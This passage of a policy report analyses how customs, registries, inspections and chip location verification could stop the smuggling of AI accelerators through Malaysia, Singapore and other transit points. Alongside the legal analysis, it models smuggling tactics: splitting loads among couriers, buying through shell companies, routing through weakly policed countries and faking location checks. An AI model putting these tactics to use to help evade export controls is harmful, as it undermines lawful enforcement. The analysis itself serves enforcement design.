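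Section 12 could be hard to use in court. The Act's definition of a restricted activity centres on weapons, chiefly weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems. A prosecutor might struggle to show that servers bound for a commercial data centre met this definition. The notice rule also depends on what the shipper knew or suspected, and a forwarder can avoid becoming suspicious by asking few questions. Adding the chips to the strategic list would let prosecutors use section 9, which does not require proof of a restricted activity.

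An officer in a warehouse also needs to know what "American AI chips" means, because an accelerator that Nvidia designed in California may be in a server labelled "Made in Taiwan". Malaysia could solve this by giving officers the same list of models and part numbers that American officers would need.

Customs has a simpler case when goods are falsely described. In February 2024, officers at Port Klang held four containers declared as aluminium flakes because the scanner images did not match the description, and found used batteries inside. A day later they held two more, declared as copper alloy, that contained cigarettes, alcohol and electronic waste. Free Malaysia Today's *Kastam rampas rokok seludup bernilai RM4.35 juta* (2024) reports that customs investigated both cases under section 135(1)(a) of the Customs Act 1967, which carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to RM500,000.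 The maximum fine is less than the value of one of the June servers, so losing the hardware would cost a smuggler far more than the fine.

A registry would fit into this system most easily through the permit. If the ministry required each permit to list serial numbers, an officer could compare the list with the labels in the crate and with the registry. Shipping an accelerator that was not on the permit would then breach Malaysian law, so the officer would not have to enforce American law.

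### Singapore prosecutes the lie

Singapore's government, by contrast, says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expects companies to take them into account (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, 12 November 2026). Malay Mail's *Nvidia chips for DeepSeek?* (2025) reports that the foreign minister had earlier said Singapore would follow internationally agreed controls.

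Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act lets officers stop goods in transit, but its control list follows the international regimes, which have not adopted the American category for AI chips. Some AI servers may be on the list for another reason, such as their encryption functions. Otherwise, shipping a truthfully described server through Changi Airport probably breaks no Singaporean export control, even if the United States would have refused a licence.

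The authorities have instead prosecuted people for deceiving the companies that sold the servers. In February 2025 they charged three men with fraud. One had allegedly claimed in 2023 that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would be the end user of certain servers. The other two had allegedly told a supplier in 2024 that the servers would stay with the authorised end user. In April 2026 prosecutors charged a woman who had allegedly conspired with those two men to convince Dell that Aperia International would be the end user, as The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* reports. They charged four companies in July.

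A fifth person faced 41 charges in November. According to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*, he was a director of one company and chief operating officer of another, and the two companies bought 917 servers, worth over $100 million, from Aperia in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Prosecutors say the companies had reason to believe that the servers were the proceeds of fraud, and have charged both. The next hearing is on 4 January 2027.

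Fraud carries up to 20 years in prison in Singapore. Prosecutors charging fraud also don't need to prove what was inside each server, which helps because they say only that the machines may have contained Nvidia chips. But these cases began after the hardware had moved on. Police have blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts, according to The Straits Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*. Nobody has reported that police recovered the 917 servers.

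A registry could help officers detect such a case earlier. If Aperia had registered the servers to its own address in Singapore, an officer who found them in a crate bound for Malaysia would have had evidence of a false end-user statement before the goods left Singapore.

### What the European Union can stop

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation covers goods with both civilian and military uses. Article 7 lets a member state prohibit the transit of listed goods from outside the EU if they are or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for certain illegally exported military equipment. Member states can extend this power to unlisted goods. It applies to goods that are transferred between planes or pass directly through a free zone.

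Authorities use this power case by case, and a server does not need an EU permit just to be transferred between flights in Frankfurt. German customs would have to find the server, and the licensing office would then have to connect it with one of those uses. The EU widened its list in 2025 to include some advanced computing circuits, so officials would also need to check the exact model. Shipments to China are more complicated because the EU's arms embargo rests on a 1989 political declaration that member states interpret differently.

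False papers give officers more grounds to act, but national law sets most of the rules on seizure and penalties. A smuggler may therefore face different consequences for the same crate in Amsterdam and in Frankfurt.

### Freedom of transit

International trade law limits what any of these countries can do to goods in transit. Article V of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) gives goods travelling between other members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) freedom of transit by "the routes most convenient for international transit". It covers air cargo, as well as goods that change vehicles or spend time in a warehouse. A member may not discriminate by origin, destination or ownership. It may require the goods to pass through a customs office, but it may not delay or restrict them unnecessarily unless the shipment fails to comply with customs rules.

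That last condition makes misdescribed servers the safest to seize, since a false declaration breaks the transit country's own rules. Seizing a truthfully described server with no registration record is harder to justify, because its owner's government could argue that the registry is a foreign list and that the missing entry harmed nobody in Malaysia. Malaysia's permit rule could also draw a complaint because it singles out chips by origin.

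Malaysia could answer with the security exception in GATT Article XXI, which lets a country take action that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in certain cases. These cases include action concerning goods traded directly or indirectly to supply a military establishment, and action taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations".

In the leading case, *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), Ukraine complained that Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing Russian territory to Kazakhstan and elsewhere. Russia replied that no WTO panel could review its security decisions. The panel disagreed, but it found that relations between the two countries had amounted to an emergency since 2014 and that Russia was entitled to act. In 2022, other panels rejected American security claims over steel and aluminium tariffs because they found no comparable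 emergency.

On that reasoning, a transit country would do better to argue that the chips may supply China's armed forces than to call the US–China rivalry an emergency. The military argument works better for a shipment to a military institute than for one to an online retailer.

A transit seizure can become a trade dispute. In 2008, Dutch customs officers at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport stopped a generic blood-pressure medicine on its way from India to Brazil because a company held a patent on it in the Netherlands. The medicine was lawful in both India and Brazil. Both countries opened WTO complaints in 2010 that relied partly on Article V, and the EU reached an understanding with India before any panel ruled. Seizing an accelerator in transit looks rather similar if it is legal to sell in the exporting country and legal to own in the importing one.

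The practical risk of a WTO challenge is small for now. Only governments can bring cases, the WTO's appeal body has not functioned since 2019, and China would be contesting restrictions on chips that it is turning away.

### China's checks on the same chips

Chinese customs has been stopping Nvidia chips for its own reasons. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that China had sent customs teams to major ports to inspect chip shipments. At first the teams were making sure that Chinese companies had stopped ordering the models Nvidia made for China. Later they also looked for smuggled high-end chips.

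In January 2026, just as the United States conditionally approved sales of the H200 to China, Chinese customs told shipping agents that the chip could not enter the country. TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that officials told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. Reuters' sources could not say whether Beijing wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, gain leverage in talks with Washington or ban the chip permanently. Officials were discussing exemptions for universities and research.

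About 600,000 Nvidia H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by November while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At $27,000 each, the price Chinese buyers were reportedly paying in January, the chips would be worth about $16 billion.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security treats the 600,000 accelerators in Hong Kong as already in China, because American export rules count Hong Kong as part of China, while Chinese customs treats Hong Kong as a separate territory and does not yet count them as imported. A registry shared between countries would therefore need to record export and import separately. Otherwise, it would list the accelerators as either delivered or missing.

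China's checks could make smuggling harder, since smugglers now have to get past officers at the receiving end too, but they don't make China a likely partner. An officer in Shenzhen who finds an undeclared H200 could learn its history from an American registry, but the query would reveal to Washington where the chip was. Beijing wants to decide which foreign chips its companies use, and it could do that by licensing a smuggled chip as easily as by seizing it.

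### Who could query a shared registry

Customs officers in friendly transit countries would need a way to check serial numbers against the registry. Interpol already runs a similar system for stolen passports. A border officer enters a passport number, and the database returns a hit if a country has reported that passport lost or stolen. The officer's government then confirms the details with the reporting country.

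A chip registry could work in much the same way. For illustration, suppose that officers in Kuala Lumpur open the 72 servers from June, each with eight accelerators. They send 576 serial numbers with the waybill number and the declared destination, and receive one of these replies for each accelerator:

| Reply | What the officers learn | What they do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matches this journey | Nothing beyond what the papers already contain | Release it if the rest of the shipment is in order |
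| Registered elsewhere | The record disagrees, but not who holds the chip | Hold it and call the registry's duty desk |
| Reported stolen or scrapped | That status | Hold it and preserve the labels as evidence |
| No such number | The manufacturer has not reported it | Ask the manufacturer whether it made the chip |

The duty desk would release the holder's name only after an official in the other country gave a reason for the request. The desk would have to answer within hours, because customs officers may have no legal ground to hold a truthfully described server for longer.

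Sending every country a scrambled copy of the list would be quicker, but it would not keep the list secret. A program can convert each serial number into a fixed string of characters, called a hash, that nobody can convert back directly. But if the numbers have 13 digits, there are only 10<sup>13</sup> possibilities. A good gaming card can calculate about 10 billion hashes a second, so it could try them all in:

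10<sup>13</sup> ÷ 10<sup>10</sup> = 1,000 seconds

The registry should keep its list of accelerator serial numbers on its own servers and answer queries one consignment at a time. It should give each customs officer a personal account, log every query and limit the number of queries. Without a limit, an intelligence service could submit millions of serial numbers and work out how many accelerators a rival country's companies hold.

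Some records will involve people under investigation. If an officer seizes a chip because of a registry entry, the suspects will soon hear about it. European police databases therefore allow discreet alerts, in which the officer notes where an object is and lets it continue. Investigators might want to do the same with one server in a suspicious series, though they would risk losing a $400,000 machine to the smuggler.

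### Getting evidence from another country

A reply from the registry is only a lead. To prove what happened, investigators need invoices, emails and bank records from abroad, and the Megaspeed case shows how slowly these can come. Singapore began investigating the company in February 2025 but did not learn that BIS was also interested in it until 24 June, when American officials carried out a check there. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether they had then gone somewhere else, but Singaporean records could not show this.

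The police wanted information from Super Micro that they considered relevant to the investigation. The Ministry of Home Affairs says that the company gave limited cooperation. It also says that Singapore asked American officials for help at a meeting in July 2025 and repeatedly from September, but has received little. In February 2026 the authorities concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

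Super Micro disputes this account. It says it has engaged with every request from Singapore and that Megaspeed was never its customer, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, declined to speculate about the American agencies' reasons and said the two countries had agreed to keep talking, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

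A registry could have shown the last registered holder of each server, though it would not have produced Super Micro's emails. It could also have notified Singapore and BIS within days that both had asked about the same serial numbers, without revealing what either was investigating.

Customs services sign mutual assistance agreements, under which one can ask another to check a declaration or supply records. The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement also requires members to answer written questions about a particular import or export declaration when the requesting country has reasonable grounds to doubt it. Members may refuse on public-interest grounds, and the requesting country must keep the answer confidential and use it only for the stated purpose. A shared registry would need an explicit agreement that replies could go to licensing officials and prosecutors as well as customs.

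Prosecutors usually have to get trial evidence from another country through mutual legal assistance, in which one justice ministry asks another to obtain it. Many countries help only if the conduct would also be a crime under their own law. An American request to Singapore would therefore be more likely to succeed if it described a false statement to Dell rather than a breach of American export rules.

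The United States can also put pressure on other countries. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or by blacklisting companies, according to The Vanguard USA. In its November 2026 rule, the department justified the new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries by citing their "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The rule also covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight. Such pressure probably contributed to Malaysia's permit rule. It could also discourage customs services from announcing seizures, since each one is evidence that smugglers use the country. It would be fairer to judge countries by how many unexplained mismatches they failed to investigate.

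### Chips that leave an international agreement

An international agreement to limit AI development would create a second kind of border, between members and non-members. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which officials track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre and refuse transfers outside the system by default. An exporter would need an unusually good reason for an exception. Of the eight proposals they compare, three include export controls on AI chips, and one would also restrict non-members' access to members' cloud computing.

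They expect tracking and transfer controls to keep working even if a violation eventually requires far fewer chips, although they accept that stealing enough chips in transit would become easier. However, their analysis sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which make up most of what an officer in a transit country must handle.

The following rules are an illustration of what a border clause might contain:

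| Journey | Possible rule | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Member to member | Inspectors seal the crates at departure and check them on arrival | Either government may be the one cheating |
| Member to member through a non-member | Avoid the route, or keep the sealed crates on the aircraft | The non-member can delay or open them |
| Member to non-member | Refuse, unless the buyer's country accepts inspections | Buyers turn to smugglers or build their own chips |
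| Non-member to non-member through a member | Stop chips that someone took unlawfully from a member | Freedom of transit protects the others |

In ordinary smuggling cases, customs and the exporter's government are on the same side, but Scher and Thiergart assume that a well-resourced government is trying to break the agreement. Such a government could order its customs service to let a shipment through, so the other members would want foreign inspectors at the factory and the receiving data centre. Scher and Thiergart also note that export controls can help by concentrating computing power in fewer countries, so that fewer governments have to take part.

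The Basel Convention on hazardous waste is a useful precedent. It generally bars members from trading waste with non-members unless they have a separate agreement with adequate safeguards. An exporting country must also notify the countries that a shipment will cross, and transit members can refuse consent. If the exporter's conduct makes a shipment illegal, the exporting country normally has to ensure that it is returned. A similar duty for accelerators would save transit countries from having to store seized servers and prosecute the cases. The comparison is imperfect because everyone involved in a chip shipment may want to keep the chips, while nobody wants to keep hazardous waste.

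### Corruption and unequal capacity

All of this depends on officers who can be bribed. A bribe of one per cent of the June shipment's value would be RM529,000, probably more than ten years' pay for a junior Malaysian officer. In March 2024, Malaysia's anti-corruption agency arrested more than 30 customs officers from the Kuala Lumpur airport cargo complex on suspicion of protecting smugglers, according to press reports at the time. Nothing published connects those arrests with the AI servers. Wealthy ports have the same problem, and Europol has described criminals in Europe paying insiders for the codes that release containers.

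A registry could make it less useful to bribe an officer to hide a mismatch. If the scanner sent serial numbers straight to the registry, the officer could not delete a mismatch afterwards, and someone in another building or country could ask why the crate left. The officer could still decline to scan the crate, so supervisors would need to compare the list of crates selected for inspection with the list of scans, and sometimes send a second team to repeat the inspection. A corrupt officer could also sell smugglers information about which serial numbers had alerts, though the query log would show who had looked them up.

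An honest customs service may still lack time and equipment. Opening every server in the June shipment and reading its labels would take 108 hours, at the earlier estimate of an hour and a half each, and turning on every machine would take more than twice as long. The titanium raid suggests one answer, borrowing specialists from other agencies. Manufacturers could lend technicians and test servers, and the United States already trains foreign customs and licensing officers through its export-control assistance programme. Since a transit country gains little from enforcing the registry, the countries that want the checks should expect to pay for much of this work.

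They also need to decide where to spend the money. If Malaysia catches 30 per cent of smuggled consignments and a neighbouring country catches 5 per cent, a smuggler who knows this will use the neighbour. Raising Malaysia's rate to 60 per cent would then catch nothing extra, while raising the neighbour's to 15 per cent would triple the smuggler's losses. Smugglers don't know the rates this precisely, and changing routes takes time and contacts, but a second scanner in Kuala Lumpur may still be worth less than a first one somewhere else.

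## Chips small enough to carry, and finding those that get through

More scanners at cargo airports would not detect an accelerator carried in a passenger's suitcase. Whether an accelerator fits in a suitcase depends on the form in which the maker sells it. The sizes and weights in the table are Nvidia's published figures, except those for the module, which are estimates. The prices are approximate because they vary a lot between buyers.

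| Form | Size | Weight | Price | Value per kilogram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 card | 27 × 11 × 4 cm | 1.2 kg | $25,000 | $21,000 |
| H100 module with heat sink | A thick paperback | 3 kg | $23,000 | $8,000 |
| Eight-H100 server | 90 × 48 × 36 cm | 130 kg | $280,000 | $2,200 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack, 72 accelerators | 2.2 m high, 1.1 m deep, 0.6 m wide | 1,360 kg | $3 million | $2,200 |

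Most of a server's weight is its case, fans and power supplies, so a bare card is worth nearly ten times as much per kilogram. Newer chips are also worth more for their weight. In mid-2025, a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips cost at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000) on China's black market, according to DIGITIMES. B300 servers cost around $1 million each there in April 2026. If both weighed about 140 kilograms, the value per kilogram rose from $3,000 to about $7,000.

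Weight doesn't prevent smuggling by air freight. Grunewald and Aird calculated that an Airbus A380 could lift about 550 servers with eight H100s each, or 4,400 accelerators, so three flights could carry more than 10,000.

### Racks and their parts

Jensen Huang has argued that Nvidia's newer systems are too big to smuggle. Fortune reported that in May 2025 he said there was no evidence of any diversion, and that a Grace Blackwell system (the family that includes the GB200) weighs "nearly two tons" and would not fit in a backpack. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 contrasted his denial with the smuggling indictments.

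Chips can be carried in a backpack, but the large smuggling cases involve freight. In July 2025, the Financial Times found that even GB200 systems were available in China, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Equipment Worth $1 Billion Has Been Reportedly Smuggled Into China*.

A rack may cause its buyer more trouble after it arrives than an ordinary server, because its power and cooling needs are hard to meet and a fault in one part can affect the rest. Nvidia told Reuters that building data centres with smuggled products is inefficient because the company services and supports only authorised ones, The Standard reported. The lack of Nvidia support probably deters buyers of racks more than buyers of ordinary servers, though DIGITIMES reports that Chinese sellers offer their own testing and after-sales support.

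Smugglers could also take a rack apart. It has 18 trays with four accelerators each, and two people could lift a tray. But the accelerators would then lose the switches that let all 72 work almost as one machine, so someone in China would have to rebuild the rack or accept slower connections. Smugglers have little reason to take racks apart while Nvidia still sells the same generation of chips in eight-accelerator servers and the H200 as a card.

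The move to racks therefore makes accelerators harder to smuggle in luggage but not much harder to smuggle in freight. This helps customs a little, since cargo at least has a waybill and a declared weight, but officers who miss one crate with a rack inside let 72 accelerators through.

### Suitcases, parcels and roads

The best-known case of smuggling in luggage dates from autumn 2023. A 26-year-old Chinese student carried six Nvidia cards from Singapore to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Semafor reports that he earned $600. Epoch AI lists the cards as A100s, which together had less computing power than two H100s. An A100 cost about $19,000 in China that year, so his fee was roughly half a per cent of the cards' value.

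Smugglers could also send a few cards at a time by parcel. American exporters generally don't need to make an export filing for goods worth $2,500 or less under one tariff code if the goods need no licence. If a smuggler sends an H100 declared as a used graphics card worth $400, there is no filing to compare with the registry. No published accelerator case seems to be based on ordinary parcels. Smugglers may avoid them because a lost parcel is expensive, or customs may not have caught any.

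In April 2024 a trader sent more than 2,000 advanced chips, worth $103 million, from Hong Kong to mainland China, according to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China* and documents he showed the New York Times. It isn't clear whether they went by road. Travellers also carry less valuable chips over the land crossings. In November 2022, officers on the border between Macau and Zhuhai found 202 ordinary computer processors under a woman's false pregnancy bump, according to press reports at the time.

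China has land borders with 14 countries, and Grunewald and Aird put the drive from Hanoi to Shenzhen at about 17 hours. They still expected smugglers to prefer air freight, because road transport is slower and more goods get damaged or stolen. They also assumed that smugglers would have no trouble on the Chinese side of the border, because Beijing would support them. China's chip inspections since 2025 make that assumption doubtful.

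Luggage accounts for very little of the documented smuggling. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions covers about 157,000 chips, and the two cases with fewer than 100 chips account for only 66 of them. *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) describes a more typical case, in which US authorities arrested four men in November 2025 for allegedly sending chips from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand to China. Epoch AI counts 400 A100s in that case. The list probably understates small-scale smuggling, though, because a courier with six cards rarely attracts prosecutors or reporters. The Wall Street Journal found many Chinese sellers who received dozens of chips a month, and some of those chips could have come in luggage.

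### Moving 10,000 accelerators six at a time

Suppose that a group wants to move 10,000 accelerators in loads of six, which takes 1,667 trips. Officers inspect 2 per cent of trips, choose each one independently of the others, and always recognise an accelerator when they see it. On average they will catch:

1,667 × 0.02 ≈ 33 couriers

The chance that every courier gets through is:

0.98^1,667 ≈ 2 × 10<sup>−15</sup>

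So the officers are almost certain to catch somebody, but the group loses only about 200 accelerators, or 2 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for larger loads. A load of 576 accelerators equals the contents of the 72 servers that Malaysia seized in June 2026, if each server held eight.

| Accelerators per load | Loads | Average number of loads caught | Chance that officers catch none | Average accelerators lost |
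| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1,667 | 33 | Practically zero | 200 |
| 64 | 157 | 3.1 | 4% | 200 |
| 576 | 18 | 0.4 | 70% | 200 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.02 | 98% | 200 |

The average loss is the same however the group divides the goods. Small loads make the loss predictable, almost always between 1 and 3 per cent, which suits a smuggler who worries only about losing hardware. But they also give officers dozens of leads, so a smuggler who worries about investigators should prefer a few big loads.

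If officers seize a fraction *p* of the accelerators, the group has to buy 1/(1 − *p*) for each one it delivers. Losing 2 per cent therefore adds only about $510 to the cost of a $25,000 accelerator. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, and ignoring other costs, officers would have to seize between a third and a half of the accelerators before the group lost money.

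Couriers are also cheap. At $1,000 a trip in wages and fares, 1,667 trips would cost about $1.7 million, less than 1 per cent of the value of the goods. Recruiting the couriers would be harder, because someone who made 100 trips would have an 87 per cent chance of getting caught at least once. The group would therefore need a lot of people, any of whom might reveal the operation.

The 2 per cent rate is close to Grunewald and Aird's guess for the share of chips that smugglers would lose on the way. Their range was 0.1 to 12 per cent, which included damage and theft as well as seizures. They also thought that officials in the likely transit countries were not trained to tell controlled chips from uncontrolled ones. If officers recognised only half the accelerators they saw, they would catch about 17 couriers, and the group would lose 1 per cent of its chips.

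The assumption of independence is less realistic, because after catching one courier, officers would probably search other passengers on the same route, and the group would probably change its route. Recognizing a card also isn't enough by itself, because an officer in Singapore may have no legal ground to keep one that was truthfully declared.

### What one seizure can reveal

A seizure hurts the group much more if it leads investigators to the supplier. In this example, officers have an even chance of catching someone by the 35th trip, when the group has sent only about 200 accelerators. If investigators could then stop the supplier immediately, they would prevent nearly all the remaining shipments.

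Investigators usually won't trace the supplier from the first seizure. If one seizure in four led them to the supplier, the group would send an average of about 1,200 accelerators before the scheme ended. If only one in 20 did, it would send about 4,900. At 20 trips a week, the group would send about 1,560 more during a three-month investigation.

A registry could improve these odds by giving investigators a holder to question. Epoch AI notes that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because catching a repeat offender can also reveal earlier shipments. Investigators won't recover the hardware that way, but they can stop the supplier from buying more.

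The group's best defence is to split its purchases as well as its shipments. Grunewald and Aird imagined a network of shell companies that each bought about 100 accelerators a year from a distributor. Buying 10,000 a year would take 100 such companies, and tracing one courier's cards might expose only one of them. They estimated that this method would add about 25 per cent to the cost of each chip, compared with about 3 per cent if a few cloud companies acted as fronts and bought in bulk. Both estimates have very wide ranges. If they are roughly right, forcing smugglers to buy in small quantities costs them far more than seizures do.

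### Finding out that chips are missing

The border check will miss most couriers, so the registry also needs a way to detect missing accelerators. Harithas proposes in *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* that exporters be required to use approved logistics companies, assigned at the point of sale, which would tell BIS about any consignment that did not arrive within a set time. This would expose a server that disappeared on its way to Jakarta, but not one that arrived and was carried out in suitcases a month later.

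Site inspections can catch that kind of diversion. Avellar and Grunewald describe a procedure in which the company sends its inventory, a plan of the racks and its delivery records in advance. Inspectors then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, take photographs and report any discrepancies.

An inspector looking for missing chips should choose serial numbers at random from the registry and ask to see those chips. If the inspector scans only what is in the racks, every chip may match its record even though others are missing. At a site with 10,000 registered accelerators, of which 500 are missing, asking for 59 gives about a 95 per cent chance of selecting at least one missing chip. If only six are missing, the inspector would have to ask for about 3,900 to have the same chance.

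Avellar and Grunewald rate inspections as highly effective but labour-intensive, and would save them for high-risk exports. BIS has too few officers in Asia to visit every data centre regularly, and replica servers can fool inspectors who read only the labels. A company can also bring chips, especially cards, back to a site before an inspection, so inspectors should arrive unannounced and check all of the company's sites on the same day.

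An inspection shows only that the chips were on site that day. Epoch AI's list includes a $120 million order, equivalent to 2,400 H100s, that was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed.

Inspecting by video is cheaper than visiting. An auditor can direct an employee with a camera to a particular rack and ask them to hold up a code, which makes it harder to substitute a recording. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as less effective than a visit because software can now generate convincing video in real time. Fixed cameras with their own cryptographic identities would help, particularly if each camera were in view of another.

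### Asking for a particular chip back

A government could also require holders to send chips in for inspection. Under a random return request, BIS would pick a serial number from the registry and give the holder 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would check the chip's identity and send it back. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) was already recommending a registry combined with random chip inspections.

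Avellar and Grunewald expect this to be cheaper than a visit for both sides, since data centres already replace failed chips. BIS could lend the holder a substitute from a reserve stock. They suggest starting with a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, because the main expense would be equipping the embassies.

A small programme could catch large diversions. If 200 of a company's 1,000 accelerators were missing, requests for ten randomly chosen accelerators would have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one of the missing ones. If the company had sold only six, the chance would be 6 per cent. Small-scale smugglers are therefore harder to catch this way, as they are at the border.

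A 48-hour deadline could give a holder time to bring back a chip that fits in a suitcase. Shenzhen is about four hours by air from Kuala Lumpur, so a courier could return with a card overnight. Avellar and Grunewald would require holders to use an established delivery company, which makes it harder to send the chip from the wrong country. BIS could also require the company to collect the chip from the registered address within a few hours, but it would have to allow for holidays and flooded roads, which would give dishonest holders more time.

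Return requests work poorly for racks. The accelerators in a GB200 NVL72 share boards with other processors, so the holder would have to drain the coolant from a tray and send in a large board. BIS would do better to send an inspector.

### Timing a chip's replies

Location verification estimates where a running chip is without anyone visiting it. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), GPS would not work well because its signals are easy to fake and often don't reach inside data centres. The main alternative uses servers at known places, called landmarks. A landmark sends the chip a new challenge, the chip signs it with its secret key, as in attestation, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes.

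Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. The signal has to go there and back, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 100 × *t* kilometres away. A chip that responds to a landmark in Singapore within 8 milliseconds is within 800 kilometres of it. The chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

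The method can confirm that a chip is in the right region, but a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is elsewhere, because the network might be busy. The holder could also delay the reply deliberately, but that would only enlarge the area where the chip might be, perhaps to the whole world, which would itself look suspicious.

Making a distant chip seem close is harder. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could use private fibre and fast connections to fool a system that assumes all data takes ordinary, indirect internet routes. The safest calculation uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The 8-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 1,200 kilometres of Singapore, which still rules out Shenzhen. An attacker who took over a landmark could falsify its measurements directly, so each chip should answer several landmarks.

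The system would cost little compared with the chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. The higher running cost is about $4 a year for each of the roughly 3 million accelerators Nvidia shipped in Blackwell's first four quarters. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. A basic version already works on the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

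The method can't locate a chip that is switched off, so it can't follow one through an airport. If a smuggler removes a module in Jakarta on 1 June and the next check is due on 30 June, BIS might learn of the problem in July, when the module is already running in Shenzhen. The module might never respond to another challenge, but BIS can compare the missing response with the registry, which still lists the module as "in use". The holder may have an innocent explanation, such as a failed part or a spare in a cupboard, and a return request for that serial number would be an easy way to find out.

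None of these checks would catch a company that takes its data to chips abroad, because every chip would still be where the registry lists it. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that smuggling hardware had become harder and that some Chinese companies were flying suitcases of hard drives abroad instead, according to Slashdot's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge US Chip Curbs Flying Suitcases of Hard Drives*. This suggests enforcement was having some effect.

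### Objections to location checks

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law opposed the Chip Security Act as introduced in 2025 because it thought the mechanism required by the bill could make the chips less secure. American and allied governments use the same chips, so an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn where sensitive computers are or disable them. The group cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. A researcher found a serious flaw in it the following year, and it never came into wide use.

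Supporters reply that a location check doesn't read anyone's data. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues in *The Chip Security Act* that manufacturers could add the check through a software update, using the attestation features already on the chips. It would show a chip's position only to within about 50 miles. Companies would keep the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

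This answers the comparison with Clipper's access to private messages, but not the broader point that any new code can contain mistakes. The group also claims that the bill forbids kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The clause it quotes only bars reading the law as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions. A manufacturer could still add one, and Congress could require one later. The policy group had some reason to worry, since the original Senate bill required officials to study ways of modifying illicitly acquired chips.

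The policy group's point about interpreting the data seems stronger. A chip in Singapore might belong to Google's regional cloud or to a Chinese shell company, and its location wouldn't show which. A registry would at least add the holder's name. But a list of names and places is more sensitive than a single measurement, so making the data easier to interpret would mean some loss of privacy.

Some secure data centres have no outside network connection, and trade associations say these centres could not comply with the bill. CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill also accepts site audits, or certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips. That seems a fair answer, though these alternatives bring back the cost of inspections.

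The two sides also disagree about sales. The policy group fears that extra components, power use and security worries would push foreign buyers towards Chinese suppliers. CAIS Action Fund expects verification to increase exports, because the United States could approve sales to countries it would otherwise consider too risky. The concern about components is weak if verification needs only a software update. The effect on sales is harder to predict, and would depend on whether Washington relaxed its restrictions in return.

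### When a violation fits in a suitcase

A much smaller number of chips could matter under an international agreement than under export controls. Koopmanschap and Barten consider what happens as AI methods improve and a developer needs less computing power to do something the agreement forbids. They expect the tracking of new chips to keep working, but they don't expect searches for hidden chips to.

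Tracking depends on the small number of factories that can make these chips. If fewer chips are enough for a violation, that doesn't make each one harder to track. In the worst case, governments could halt production.

Smaller data centres are harder to find. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. One satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's. At 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container, and millions of ordinary businesses each use a similar amount of electricity. These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site.

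Portability makes theft in transit a more serious problem for tracking than Koopmanschap and Barten suggest. They don't think easier theft makes tracking fail at any particular size, but one of the agreements they compare would require monitoring any group of chips with the computing power of 16 H100s. Sixteen H100 cards weigh about 19 kilograms, within the usual limit for one checked suitcase. With newer chips, a single server with eight B200s would exceed the threshold.

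The table applies the splitting calculation to different thresholds, again with six H100s per trip and a 2 per cent inspection rate.

| H100s needed for a violation | Trips | Chance that every courier gets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1,667 | Practically zero |
| 1,000 | 167 | 3% |
| 100 | 17 | 71% |
| 16 | 3 | 94% |

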